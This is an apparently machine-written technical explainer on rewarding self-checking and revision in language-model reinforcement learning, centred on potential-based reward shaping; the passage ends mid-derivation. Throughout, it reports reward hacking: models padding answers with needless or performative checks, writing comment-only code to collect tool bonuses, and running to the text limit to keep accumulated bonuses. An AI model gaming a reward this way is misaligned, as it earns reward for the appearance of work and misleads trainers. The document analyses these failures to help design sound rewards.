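# Writing rewards for self-verification and revision as potential differences

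## How answering, checking and revising become a reward problem

A language model often writes a first answer, may check it for mistakes, may revise it, and then submits a final answer. To train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at many problems, and an algorithm raises the probability of the text that led to high scores. If the grader scores only the final answer, a check is rewarded only when it leads to a better answer. The score also gives little information about which steps helped, because it applies to everything the model wrote. Some developers therefore add a reward for the checking or revising itself.

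Adding such rewards to the one that defines the task is called reward shaping. Its known danger is that a learner gets better at collecting the added reward but no better, or worse, at the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of added reward that avoids this. It assigns a number, called the potential, to every situation and rewards the learner based on changes in that number. Whether a bonus for checking or revising can take this form depends on details that require a few terms to describe.

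### One episode, step by step

A model solving a competition mathematics problem writes a draft, an answer that it can still check, revise or submit. A check is text or a tool call that tests the current draft without altering it, such as substituting the solution into the equation or running a short program. A revision replaces the current draft with another. Submission ends the episode and sends the draft to the grader, which returns the outcome reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

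Real training set-ups look much like this. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models whose output consisted of three kinds of action, "solve", "verify" and "end". A small program converted each verification into a verdict. "Incorrect" led to a new attempt and "correct" ended the episode. In one version of the training, the only task reward was 1 or −1 for the last solution. *S²R* required a check after every draft, but in the episode described here the model may also submit without checking, so it has to learn when a check is worth making.

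Reinforcement learning has standard terms for the parts of this story. The *state* is the situation in which the model acts. The *policy* is the rule by which it acts: for every state, a probability for each possible next action. A *reward* is a number that arrives after a step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards, with later ones weighted down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

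The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a learner with γ near zero short-sighted. When γ is near one, later rewards count almost in full. The discounted sum of rewards starting at a later step is the return-to-go from that step. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return from every state. Several policies may tie, so there can be more than one optimal policy.

For a language model, the state is the prompt and every token (a word or piece of a word) produced so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). The reward is zero until the token that marks the end, which receives the score for the complete response. An analyst can also group a few hundred tokens into one larger action and call it "a check".

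A state of this kind, called a history state, has two properties that matter for bonuses. It contains a full record of what the model has done, including how often it has checked and the result of each check, and it never recurs, because the text only grows. The model still has to estimate whether the draft is right, even though the problem and the draft together determine this when the problem has one correct answer. The probabilities below are averages over many problems and drafts of the same kind.

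Language-model training usually sets the discount factor γ to 1, which means that rewards are not discounted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that an episode is one response, and responses are finite, so the sum of rewards stays finite without a discount. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same convention and ends an episode at the end token or at a maximum length. However, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) notes that most rigorous analyses of the standard training methods assume γ is below 1, so much of the older theory does not carry over. A single finite reward at the end does still keep the returns finite.

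Some papers do use discounting, which matters for checking because it penalizes every extra step. *GEM* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. Smaller values of γ pushed the model towards fewer turns, close to the log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 needed when each guess halves the range. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting for the same purpose, and proves that in a finite problem a policy that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is also optimal with no discount. From here on, γ is 1 unless stated otherwise, and extra steps carry an explicit penalty instead.

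### A hard problem and an easy one

Suppose the model's draft answer to a hard problem is right with probability 0.6. A check flags 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones. Revising a flagged draft gives a right answer with probability 0.5. A right answer adds 1 to the reward, a check subtracts 0.02, and a revision subtracts 0.05. In this basic version, the model checks at most once and revises at most once.

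Submitting at once is worth 0.60. If the model checks first, the check reports a fault with probability

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38.

Most of these drafts really are wrong. A draft with a reported fault is right with probability 0.06/0.38, about 0.16, so a revision that succeeds half the time is a large improvement even after its cost. A draft that passes is right with probability 0.54/0.62, about 0.87, and the model does best to submit it. The accuracy of checking, and revising only after a reported fault, is therefore

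0.54 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.73.

The expected penalty is 0.02 for the check and 0.38 × 0.05 = 0.019 for the revision, which leaves a net value of 0.691. This is 0.091 more than submitting at once, so an optimal policy checks even without a bonus.

On an easy problem, where the draft is right with probability 0.98 and all other rates and values are unchanged, most fault reports are false alarms. The check reports a fault in a right draft with probability 0.098 and in a wrong draft with probability 0.016, counting how often each kind of draft occurs. A draft with a reported fault is therefore still right with probability 0.098/0.114, about 0.86, and replacing it with a revision that is right half the time would make a right answer less likely. The model should submit the draft whatever the check reports. This is a needless check, one whose possible results would not change what the model should do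 next, and it lowers the reward by 0.02.

| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Draft right | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Check reports a fault | 0.38 | 0.114 |
| Draft right, given a reported fault | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Draft right, given no reported fault | 0.87 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy if the model checks, and revises after a reported fault | 0.73 | 0.939 |
| Net value of doing so | 0.691 | 0.913 |
| Net value of submitting at once | 0.60 | 0.98 |

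If p is the probability that the draft is right, the gain from checking and then revising after a fault report is 0.34 − 0.415p, which reaches zero between the two problems, at p ≈ 0.82. From there up to about 0.87, a fault report would still justify a revision, but such reports are too rare to make up for the penalty for checking. Above 0.87, a fault report would no longer justify a revision, so the check is needless in the strict sense. At p = 0.98, checking would not be worthwhile even if revisions never failed, although revisions on easy problems probably do succeed more than half the time. Accuracy would rise to 0.996, but the penalties for checking and revising would reduce the net value to 0.970, below the 0.98 from submitting at once.

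The arithmetic is an instance of an identity in Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. They write the error after correction as

e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d r_p) + (1 − e₀)φρ,

where e₀ is the error before correction, r_d the share of wrong answers that the check catches, r_p the share of those that the revision repairs, φ the share of right answers that the check wrongly flags, and ρ the share of those that the revision spoils. The hard problem gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27, which is the accuracy of 0.73 again. As e₀ shrinks, the first term has less and less to offer, and an answer source near its ceiling can only lose. With the rates that Polat and colleagues measured for molecular formulas the identity predicts an error of 4.5%, and they observed 4%. Their checks compare claims with chemical databases and hand the model the correct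 value, so their repairs succeed in 80% to 97% of cases, far above the 0.5 of the example.

The example's rates imply that the procedure corrects 40% of wrong drafts and makes 5% of right ones wrong. *BiVerify* (2026), which tests a method of checking mathematical answers, reports similar rates. The method corrected 40.3% of 647 wrong answers and made 4.1% of 543 right ones wrong. Two competing methods corrected only 9.4% and 12.2% of the same wrong answers.

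The 80% detection rate is somewhat generous for a model that checks its own work, and a better model's checks are not necessarily worth more. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports counts for two Llama models on 500 competition problems. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, got 59% of first answers right, and its checks flagged 66% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, which is close to the hard problem. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, flagged only 13% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. At the example's costs and revision rate, the larger model's check would add 1.5 points of accuracy, which is less than the check would cost.

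How often self-correction spoils a right answer also depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revisit their own answers without outside help. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify, the second pass turned right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of all cases. On two broader reasoning benchmarks the figure reached 13.25%, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, spoiled slightly more multiple-choice answers than it repaired. *MatSciBench* (2025) found that self-correction did more harm on easy problems, lowering accuracy across five models by 2.6% on easy materials-science questions and by 1.1% on hard ones. In about 70% of the spoiled answers, the model had reported an error that wasn't there. A policy that checks everything is therefore a poor target for training, because the right amount of checking depends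 on the problem, the quality of the checks and the compute they use.

### Paying for a change in potential

A potential is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. A potential difference is an extra payment, on top of the task reward, for the step from a state s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, this reward is the change in the potential Φ, so it is positive when the step raises Φ and negative when the step lowers it.

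Any values of the potential would illustrate this. Suppose it is 1 at the bare question, 2 after a draft, 5 after a check, 3 after a revision, and 0 when the episode has ended. A model that drafts, checks, revises and submits receives +1, +3, −2 and −3, a total of −1. A model that drafts and submits at once receives +1 and −2, which is also −1. The check added 3 points when it happened, but it did not raise the total reward.

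The reason is a cancellation, the telescoping sum. Let an episode pass through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The payment for step t carries the weight γᵗ, like any reward at that point, so the extra payments add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], for t from 0 to n − 1.

Multiplying out the bracket splits this into two sums:

Σ γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ).

In the first sum every term has the same index in the exponent and in the state, so it is the second sum shifted by one place. Written out in full:

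[γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γⁿΦ(sₙ)] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

Everything from γΦ(s₁) to γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, carries out this derivation for finite episodes, where it also holds for γ = 1. The term Φ(s₀) depends only on the question. The other term depends on where the episode stopped, and setting the final state's potential to zero removes it. Every episode that starts from the same question then receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), whatever the model does.

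The same argument works from the middle of an episode. From a state s onwards, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s) along every possible continuation. In slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*) describes the effect on the value of an action, meaning the expected return if the model takes that action and then acts optimally. The extra rewards lower the value of every action in s by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Klassen also points out that the shift is the same for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays exactly as close to optimal.

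The potential may depend on the entire history, which makes it usable for text, but the discount in the shaping reward must equal the discount in the return, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states for rewards of this type. This condition is easy to overlook in an implementation. Suppose a developer trains with γ = 1 but copies a shaping reward of 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) from older code. The potentials then don't fully cancel, and each intermediate state adds −0.01Φ to the return. If Φ is positive, this slightly penalizes every additional step, including useful checks.

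### What the 1999 theorem guarantees

The first half of Ng and colleagues' theorem is a sufficiency result. If the added reward is a potential difference, the problem has the same optimal policies with it as without it. This property is called policy invariance. It holds for every environment and every choice of Φ, even a badly mistaken one, so a developer can rely on it without knowing how often drafts are wrong or how good the checks are. Policy invariance does not determine how quickly training finds the optimal policies.

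The result grew out of failures. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's simplified version has a row of places, a penalty of 1 point per step, 100 points at the goal and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point per round trip indefinitely, which eventually exceeds the 100 points at the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each place towards the goal, a step back loses a further 3 points. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

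Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual steps in such a loop may still earn a positive reward from a potential difference, correcting the common overstatement that none do. The loop as a whole gives no advantage. With γ = 1, the rewards around it sum to zero. With a smaller γ, they may not, but the rewards after the loop make up the difference, so the total for the episode is unchanged.

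In language generation, a loop can return to an earlier draft but not to an earlier state, because the text has grown in the meantime. A model might replace one answer with a second and then restore the first. A potential that depends only on the current draft would then rise and fall back to its original value, or fall and rise back. The model would gain reward when the potential rises and lose the same amount when it falls.

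In the second half of the theorem, which establishes necessity, Ng and colleagues show that any other transformation, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for classifiers, restates the claim in full: if the added reward is not a potential difference, there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy of the altered problem is optimal in the original one. The idea is simple when γ is 1. An added reward that is not a potential difference must give different totals to two routes between some pair of states. One can then build an environment in which the route with the smaller total is better for the task, but by less than the gap between the totals, so the added reward reverses the choice.

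Necessity means that no bonus other than a potential difference is safe for all dynamics. Bahrpeyma warns against concluding that every other bonus spoils every task, since some are safe under extra assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task. A bonus for checking that is not a potential difference may therefore be harmless on a particular set of problems. To confirm this, a developer needs the numbers for those problems, such as the 0.091 that a check gains on the hard problem and the 0.02 that it loses on the easy one.

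## Fixed bonuses for each check

The simplest way to reward checking is to add a fixed bonus b for each check, so an episode with N checks receives bN on top of the outcome reward, whatever the checks find. On the easy problem above, where the draft is right with probability 0.98, each check carries a penalty of 0.02 and cannot improve on submitting the draft. With b = 0.05, however, each check adds a net 0.03. The model's expected reward is 0.98 if it submits at once, 1.01 after one check and 1.28 after ten, so the best policy is to keep checking until it reaches the text limit. By the 33rd check, the total net bonus is larger than the expected reward for the answer.

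### When a bonus changes the best decision

Let c be the cost of a check and v its value, meaning how much it raises the expected reward, net of revision costs, if the model makes the best use of the result. The best use may be to ignore the result, so v is never negative. Without a bonus, the model should check when v is greater than c. With the bonus, it should check when v + b is greater than c. The decision therefore changes wherever a check is not worth its cost but b exceeds the shortfall:

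0 < c − v < b.

If b is larger than c, the bonus outweighs the loss from every check that was not worth making, because that loss is never more than c. If b is smaller than c, the bonus changes only borderline cases. In the running example, the model should check when the draft's probability of being right is at most about 0.82. A bonus of 0.01 raises that limit to about 0.84, and a needless check still lowers the reward by 0.01. Some training set-ups don't penalize extra text, so c is zero and any positive bonus makes needless checks increase the reward.

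Adding the bonus lowers the expected task reward, minus the costs of checks and revisions, by at most b times the expected number of extra checks. This follows because the policy that is best with the bonus must collect at least as much total reward, bonuses included, as the policy that was best without it. A small bonus therefore does little harm if it adds few checks, but once b exceeds c, only the text limit keeps their number down.

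### Needless, repeated and performative checks

On the easy problem, all ten checks are unnecessary. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) describes similar behaviour in a model that manipulates images by writing code. Without penalties for unnecessary actions, the model learned to collect reward through actions such as rotating an image that was already upright.

On the hard problem, the first check is worth making even without the bonus, which only raises its gain from 0.091 to 0.141. If the draft passes, it is right with probability 0.87. A fault report from a second check, even an independent one, would then not quite justify a revision. Repeating the same calculation is worth even less because it returns the same result. With the bonus, either check yields a net 0.03.

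A performative check tests nothing, so it can be much shorter than a real one. If it has a quarter of the length and penalty of a real check, it nets 0.045, against 0.03 for a needless real check. When length is limited, a bonus meant to encourage checking can even reduce it, because performative checks can displace a useful one. Four of them fit in the space of one real check and net 0.18, more than the 0.141 from the real check on the hard problem.

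Models have found this shortcut in training, although the published cases involve tool calls in general. In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave a model that reads images and text a bonus for writing code. At first the model wrote code that ran, but with more training it settled on exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. *CodeDance* (2025) reports that a reward for every successful tool call also led to code consisting only of comments.

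Models can also produce text that only looks like deliberation without such a bonus. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the internal activations of nine open models to estimate when each had settled on an answer. In 314 responses that continued past that point, the answer never changed during the steps they classed as performative. This is partly true by definition, since they classed a step as performative only if the estimated probability of the answer barely moved. Replacing those steps with other text lowered final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is stronger evidence that the steps contributed little.

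### The bicycle that rode in circles

The simulated bicycle described earlier, from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), rode in circles because it received another reward on every lap. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, using a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The learner received 1 point for every move right or down, so it could collect points by going back and forth. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, it got worse at reaching the goal as training went on. The same kind of reward did less harm when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, because the aim there was to keep going as long as possible.

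Checking is more like the grid example than the pole example. A check raises the total reward by b without changing the draft, so it completes a cycle in one step. A penalty for riding away would have fixed the bicycle's reward, but a check has no opposite move to penalize. The bonus could instead come from a potential equal to b times the number of checks so far, in which case the agent would lose the accumulated bonus at submission.

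### Caps, length penalties and payment for right answers

Developers usually try to keep the bonus but restrict it. The table shows three common restrictions applied to the easy problem. For each one, it gives the change in expected reward, relative to submitting at once, for a model that submits its draft regardless of the check results.

| Payment rule | One real check | Ten real checks | One performative check | Ten performative checks |
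|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.005 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 for every check | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.045 | +0.45 |
| 0.05 for the first check only | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.045 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 for every check, with a length penalty | −0.02 | −0.20 | +0.033 | +0.33 |
| 0.05 for every check if the answer is right | +0.029 | +0.29 | +0.044 | +0.44 |

A cap ends the repetition but still rewards one needless or performative check on every easy problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point, for grid worlds and simulated robots, that a one-time bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which course of action the learner prefers. In *DeepEyesV2*, the model could earn the bonus at most once per question, and it learned to write one block of comments per question.

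Small changes to a capped rule can have large effects. *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific questions with images, at first received a perfect tool score for making no calls, so it stopped using tools. The revised rule added a bonus for making at least one call, gave the full tool score for exactly one call, and reduced that score from the second call on. This prevented the collapse in tool use, but the rule rewards one call on every question, including those that need none.

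A length penalty lowers the reward for every token. In the table, it lowers the net reward for a real check by 0.05, which exactly cancels the bonus, while a performative check a quarter as long still nets about 0.033. The penalty also discourages useful checks. To counter this, *REA-RL* (2025) adds a reward based on how densely words such as "wait" and "check" occur in a response. It penalizes only responses in the lowest 20% for density, so adding more of these words above that level doesn't increase the reward. Below that level, the words count whether or not they introduce a real test.

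Giving the bonus only for right answers makes the incentive to check strongest where checks are least useful. The expected bonus per check is b times the probability of a right answer. That is 0.049 on the easy problem, almost the full amount, but 0.005 on a problem where the answer is right one time in ten, which is too little to make a check worthwhile. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to teach a model to zoom into images, giving the bonus if the answer was right and the model had zoomed at least once. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) object that the rule gives helpful and unhelpful calls the same credit.

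In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured what such training produces, using a benchmark of questions about small objects in large images. They asked another model whether any of the cropped images showed the object in question. Only 57% of the *DeepEyes* model's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with such a crop, so the rest did not depend on a crop of the object.

*DeepEyes* still raised accuracy on that benchmark from 71.2% to 90.1%. The training data is probably part of the reason. Among the fine-grained visual questions, Zheng and colleagues kept only those that the model could solve by looking at the right region, so zooming in was usually useful. The same bonus failed in *DeepEyesV2*, where the tool was code and the model could easily write an empty call.

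Some rewards depend on the effect of the check instead. *SRPO* (2025) rewards a reflection that corrects an error or keeps a right answer right, and penalizes one that does harm. On the easy problem, a needless check followed by submission still qualifies for the reward 98% of the time. *FaithEyes* bases its reward on the share of tool calls that a judge finds helpful, so the model gains nothing by repeating them. But a crop counts as helpful if it shows the relevant object, even when the model could already see that object clearly in the full image.

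### How often checks change the answer

A fixed bonus wastes more reward when more of a model's checks are already useless. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks in *First Try Matters*, with 3,427 responses per model. They used a language model to find every candidate answer in the reasoning and treated everything after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems.

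Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, also looked at checks of intermediate results. They had GPT-5 label the reasoning steps of four models on four mathematics benchmarks, and found that about 85% to 95% of checks only confirmed the earlier result. The share varies with the problems, and was about 70% in a separate collection of 10,000 checks.

A check that confirms a result can still be useful. On the hard problem, 62% of checks report no fault, but checking is clearly worthwhile because it can't be known in advance which checks will find one. Long and colleagues tested this by interrupting checks as they began. Stopping all of them shortened the reasoning by 11% to 13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. Stopping only those that resembled past needless checks shortened it by 8% to 9% and changed accuracy by between −0.9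 and +0.6 points. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that corrections are rare but valuable. Where a check led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%, and the corrected steps contributed to a right final answer more often than the originals did (20% against 5%).

These studies measured existing models, not the effect of a bonus, but they indicate what a bonus would achieve. If 2% of checks turn a wrong answer into a right one, and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the average check gains 0.02, just enough to offset a penalty of 0.02 per check. A bonus of 0.05 per check would then add up to 2.5 for every corrected answer, more than the reward for the answer itself.

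### When checking and repairing stop helping

In many systems a check leads directly to a repair, and then extra rounds can do more than waste text. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model this with two probabilities: α, that a repair makes a wrong answer right, and β, that it makes a right answer wrong. If the current answer is right with probability p, one more repair changes that probability by

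(1 − p)α − pβ.

This is positive only while p is below α/(α + β). In the running example, a revision is right half the time whether or not the draft was right, so the limit is 0.5, or 0.45 after including the penalty for revising. After a reported fault, p is 0.16 on the hard problem, which is below that limit, and 0.86 on the easy one, which is far above it. The limits that Wu and colleagues measured ranged from 0.29 to 0.95, so no single number of rounds suits every system.

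They tested the consequences on 500 school mathematics problems, using a small model and a deliberately unsuitable repair prompt. Without repair, 70.0% of answers were right. Five rounds of repair, carried out regardless of the checker's result, reduced this to 11.6%. A rule that stopped repairs once the estimated gain was no longer positive reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 repairs, though its advantage over no repair was within the margin of error. In a more favourable setting, five rounds raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the stopping rule reached 84.5%. Most of the settings were stress tests, so the fall to 11.6% does not show how repair usually performs.

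A bonus of 0.05 for each of five checks would add 0.25, less than the 0.584 lost through bad repairs. The best policy would therefore check five times and keep its first answer, if the rules allowed it. In *S²R*, described earlier, a verdict of "correct" ends the episode and "incorrect" leads to a new attempt. A per-check bonus in such a system would reward false fault reports, because the model could earn another bonus only by reporting a fault.

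### Starting a behaviour that the model rarely tries

Fixed bonuses remain attractive because a program can count checks without a judge, a correctness estimate or labelled steps. They can also keep the model checking early in training, when its revisions are still poor. Suppose revisions on the hard problem at first succeed only 10% of the time. A draft with a reported fault is still right 16% of the time, so the model does better to ignore the report. The check then brings no benefit and lowers the reward by 0.02, and the outcome reward trains the model to stop checking before its revisions can improve. With a bonus of 0.05, checks still raise the total reward, so they keep appearing in the training attempts, where some lead to revisions that the model can learn from.

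*Pixel Reasoner* (2025) calls this obstacle a "learning trap". Hong and colleagues saw it when they trained a model without a bonus. The model's early code was often faulty, and it stopped writing code. With the bonus, it learned to write runnable code before it found the shortcut. But a bonus cannot reward a behaviour that never occurs. If one attempt in 1,000 contains a check and training samples 16 attempts per problem, about 98% of problems produce no check to reward.

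Worked examples can start the behaviour without a bonus. Hong and colleagues trained their final model first on examples of successful tool use, then rewarded only accuracy and format. The model learned to choose when to use its tools. A model's initial checks need not be very accurate. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified task, that self-checking improves accuracy if the checker's error rates stay within certain bounds. A fixed bonus does not depend on those error rates.

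As a compromise, *Pixel Reasoner* rewards visual operations only while the model uses them on a question less often than a target rate, and it limits the number of operations per response. The bonus fades as the model learns to use these operations, but it continues to push the model towards the target rate even on questions where the model should not use them.

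## Why a difference must be repaid when the answer is submitted

A fixed bonus rewards every check, while a potential difference adds the same total to every episode. In language generation, the two can give the same reward at every step except the last, so policy invariance depends on the reward the model receives when it submits its answer.

### The fixed bonus is already a difference

A history state records the number of checks so far, so a developer can legitimately choose

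Φ(s) = 0.05 × number of checks in s.

A check raises this potential by 0.05, and drafting and revising leave it unchanged. With γ = 1, rewarding the potential difference at each of these steps gives 0.05 for every check and nothing for drafting or revising, which is the same as the fixed bonus in the previous section.

The same construction works for any bonus that depends only on the text so far. Let Φ(s) be the total bonus the model has collected by the time it reaches s. The difference between two successive totals is then the latest bonus. Requiring a bonus to be a potential difference therefore excludes none of these bonuses, not even one that rewards arithmetic mistakes. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta et al., 2024) makes the same observation about bonuses for curiosity and exploration, which are already potential differences at every step but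 the last.

Writing the reward as a potential difference ruled out a reward for the bicycle's laps, because each lap ended where it began, so its differences add up to zero. But a text never returns to an earlier state, and only one route leads from the question to any given text, so there can't be two routes with different totals.

Routes can meet only at the end, and only if every submission leads to the same "finished" state. An episode with no checks reaches that state with a total bonus of 0, and an episode with ten checks reaches it with 0.50. Potential differences add up to the same total along every route between the same two states, so no potential can produce both totals, and the fixed bonus stops being a potential difference at this last step.

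### What the repayment does

Setting the potential of the finished state to zero makes the last bonus 0 − Φ(last text). Ten checks add 0.50 to the reward, and submitting the answer subtracts 0.50. On the easy problem, where each check lowers the reward by 0.02, the model's expected reward after ten checks is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, the same as without a bonus.

Subtracting the earlier check rewards at submission also corrects each decision along the way. Suppose the model has made three checks on the easy problem. Submitting now gives 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83, while making a fourth check first gives 0.05 − 0.02 + 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.81, which is lower by the 0.02 penalty for the check. On the hard problem, the first check still gains 0.091. Performative checks don't increase the total reward, even if the program that counts checks can't detect them, because it subtracts whatever reward it gave for them.

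Without the repayment, the telescoping sum from the first section leaves

shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(question).

The model can't change the last term, so with γ = 1 it maximizes the original return plus Φ(final state). Any potential therefore becomes a second goal. Here, the model gains 0.05 for every check in the final text. If the potential were a judge's score for the current draft, the model would gain the judge's score for the submitted answer.

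Grześ demonstrates the effect with two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting point with potential 0, the first ending yields 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step. He withdrew the idea because the sum of the shaping rewards then stops at the potential of the state before the ending, and those potentials can differ in the same way. For checks, giving no shaping reward at submission restores the fixed bonus.

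The potential at the end does not have to be zero. Bahrpeyma's condition is that the leftover term does not depend on the model's actions, and a final potential of zero is the standard way to meet it. With γ = 1, any constant shared by all endings also meets it. With a smaller γ, a positive constant K contributes γⁿK in an episode of n steps, which is larger for shorter episodes and so rewards early submission.

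This condition is easy to miss because it is not part of the 1999 theorem. According to Forbes and colleagues, Ng and colleagues proved their result for tasks that never end or that end in a single absorbing state, which the learner can't leave. A single absorbing state has only one potential, so final potentials can't differ. If a training program instead treats each finished text as a separate final state with its own score, each text has its own final potential.

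*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) includes the repayment. It trains simulated robots with a potential learned from a model's comparisons of images, and sets that potential to zero in terminal states and keeps it below 0.9 elsewhere. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the last step still brings a positive reward after the repayment. The check-counting potential has no such ceiling, and after 20 checks the repayment equals the whole reward for a right answer.

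### Learning with a large loss at the end

Forbes and colleagues extend the repayment to any bonus that does not depend on future actions. The learner receives the bonus as usual until the last step, which subtracts the total bonus received so far, adjusted for discounting. They tested it on an 8-by-8 grid where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent earned an exploration bonus that shrank each time it revisited a place.

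The plain method failed in two of three settings, where the agent almost always ran to the 640-step limit. Forbes and colleagues suspect that the large deduction at the end taught the agent that late states were bad. They then subtracted the average bonus from each bonus, which makes the expected deduction zero. With this change, the agent learned the task in 1.67 and 1.26 million steps in those two settings. With the ordinary bonus, it took 2.88 and 6.07 million steps and settled on routes about ten steps longer. In the third setting, which had the smallest bonus, the agent learned slightly faster with the ordinary bonus.

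These are small grid worlds, but a language model could face the same difficulty. It would lose reward when it submits its answer, a step it has to learn to take.

### Episodes that end at the text limit

A model that writes too much reaches the text limit without submitting an answer. If the program subtracts the accumulated bonus only after a submission, that model keeps the bonus.

The table gives the expected reward on the easy problem, with a limit that allows 40 checks. An episode that reaches the limit receives no outcome reward.

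| Checks made | Submits, keeps bonus | Submits, repays bonus | Reaches limit, keeps bonus | Reaches limit, repays bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 40 | 2.18 | 0.18 | 1.20 | −0.80 |

If only submission triggers the repayment, the model can earn any of the rewards in the second and third columns. The highest is 1.20, for making 40 checks and never submitting an answer. This is worse than having no repayment at all, because under the ordinary fixed bonus the best policy also makes as many checks as it can, but then submits an answer that is right 98% of the time.

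A tighter limit does not fully solve the problem. With room for only 30 checks, submitting at once is the best policy again, since 30 checks without an answer earn 0.90. But a model that has already made 20 checks, perhaps because it is still learning, now gets 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02 for submitting and at least 0 for continuing. Training would then discourage submission in the long episodes where the model most needs to stop. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, by Wang and colleagues, similarly warns that repeated bonuses in tasks that end can favour longer episodes or delayed endings.

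Some systems grade the current draft when the model reaches the length limit. If they don't also subtract the bonus at that point, a model that reaches the limit has its answer graded and keeps the bonus, so the best policy is always to reach the limit.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a fixed step limit. In a grid world, the same position can then have a potential of zero in an episode that ends there and its usual value in another. This doesn't happen with text, because the state includes the text's length. A text at the length limit always ends the episode, so its potential can be zero and still depend only on the state.

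### Discounts that do not match

The repayment must also count for as much as the bonuses it cancels. The first section described an undiscounted return combined with discounted payments, which penalizes extra steps if the potential is positive. The opposite mistake favours delay. Suppose the return uses γ = 0.99 per step but the payments are plain differences, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With a final potential of zero, the payments in an episode then add up to

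−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ), for t from 1 to n − 1.

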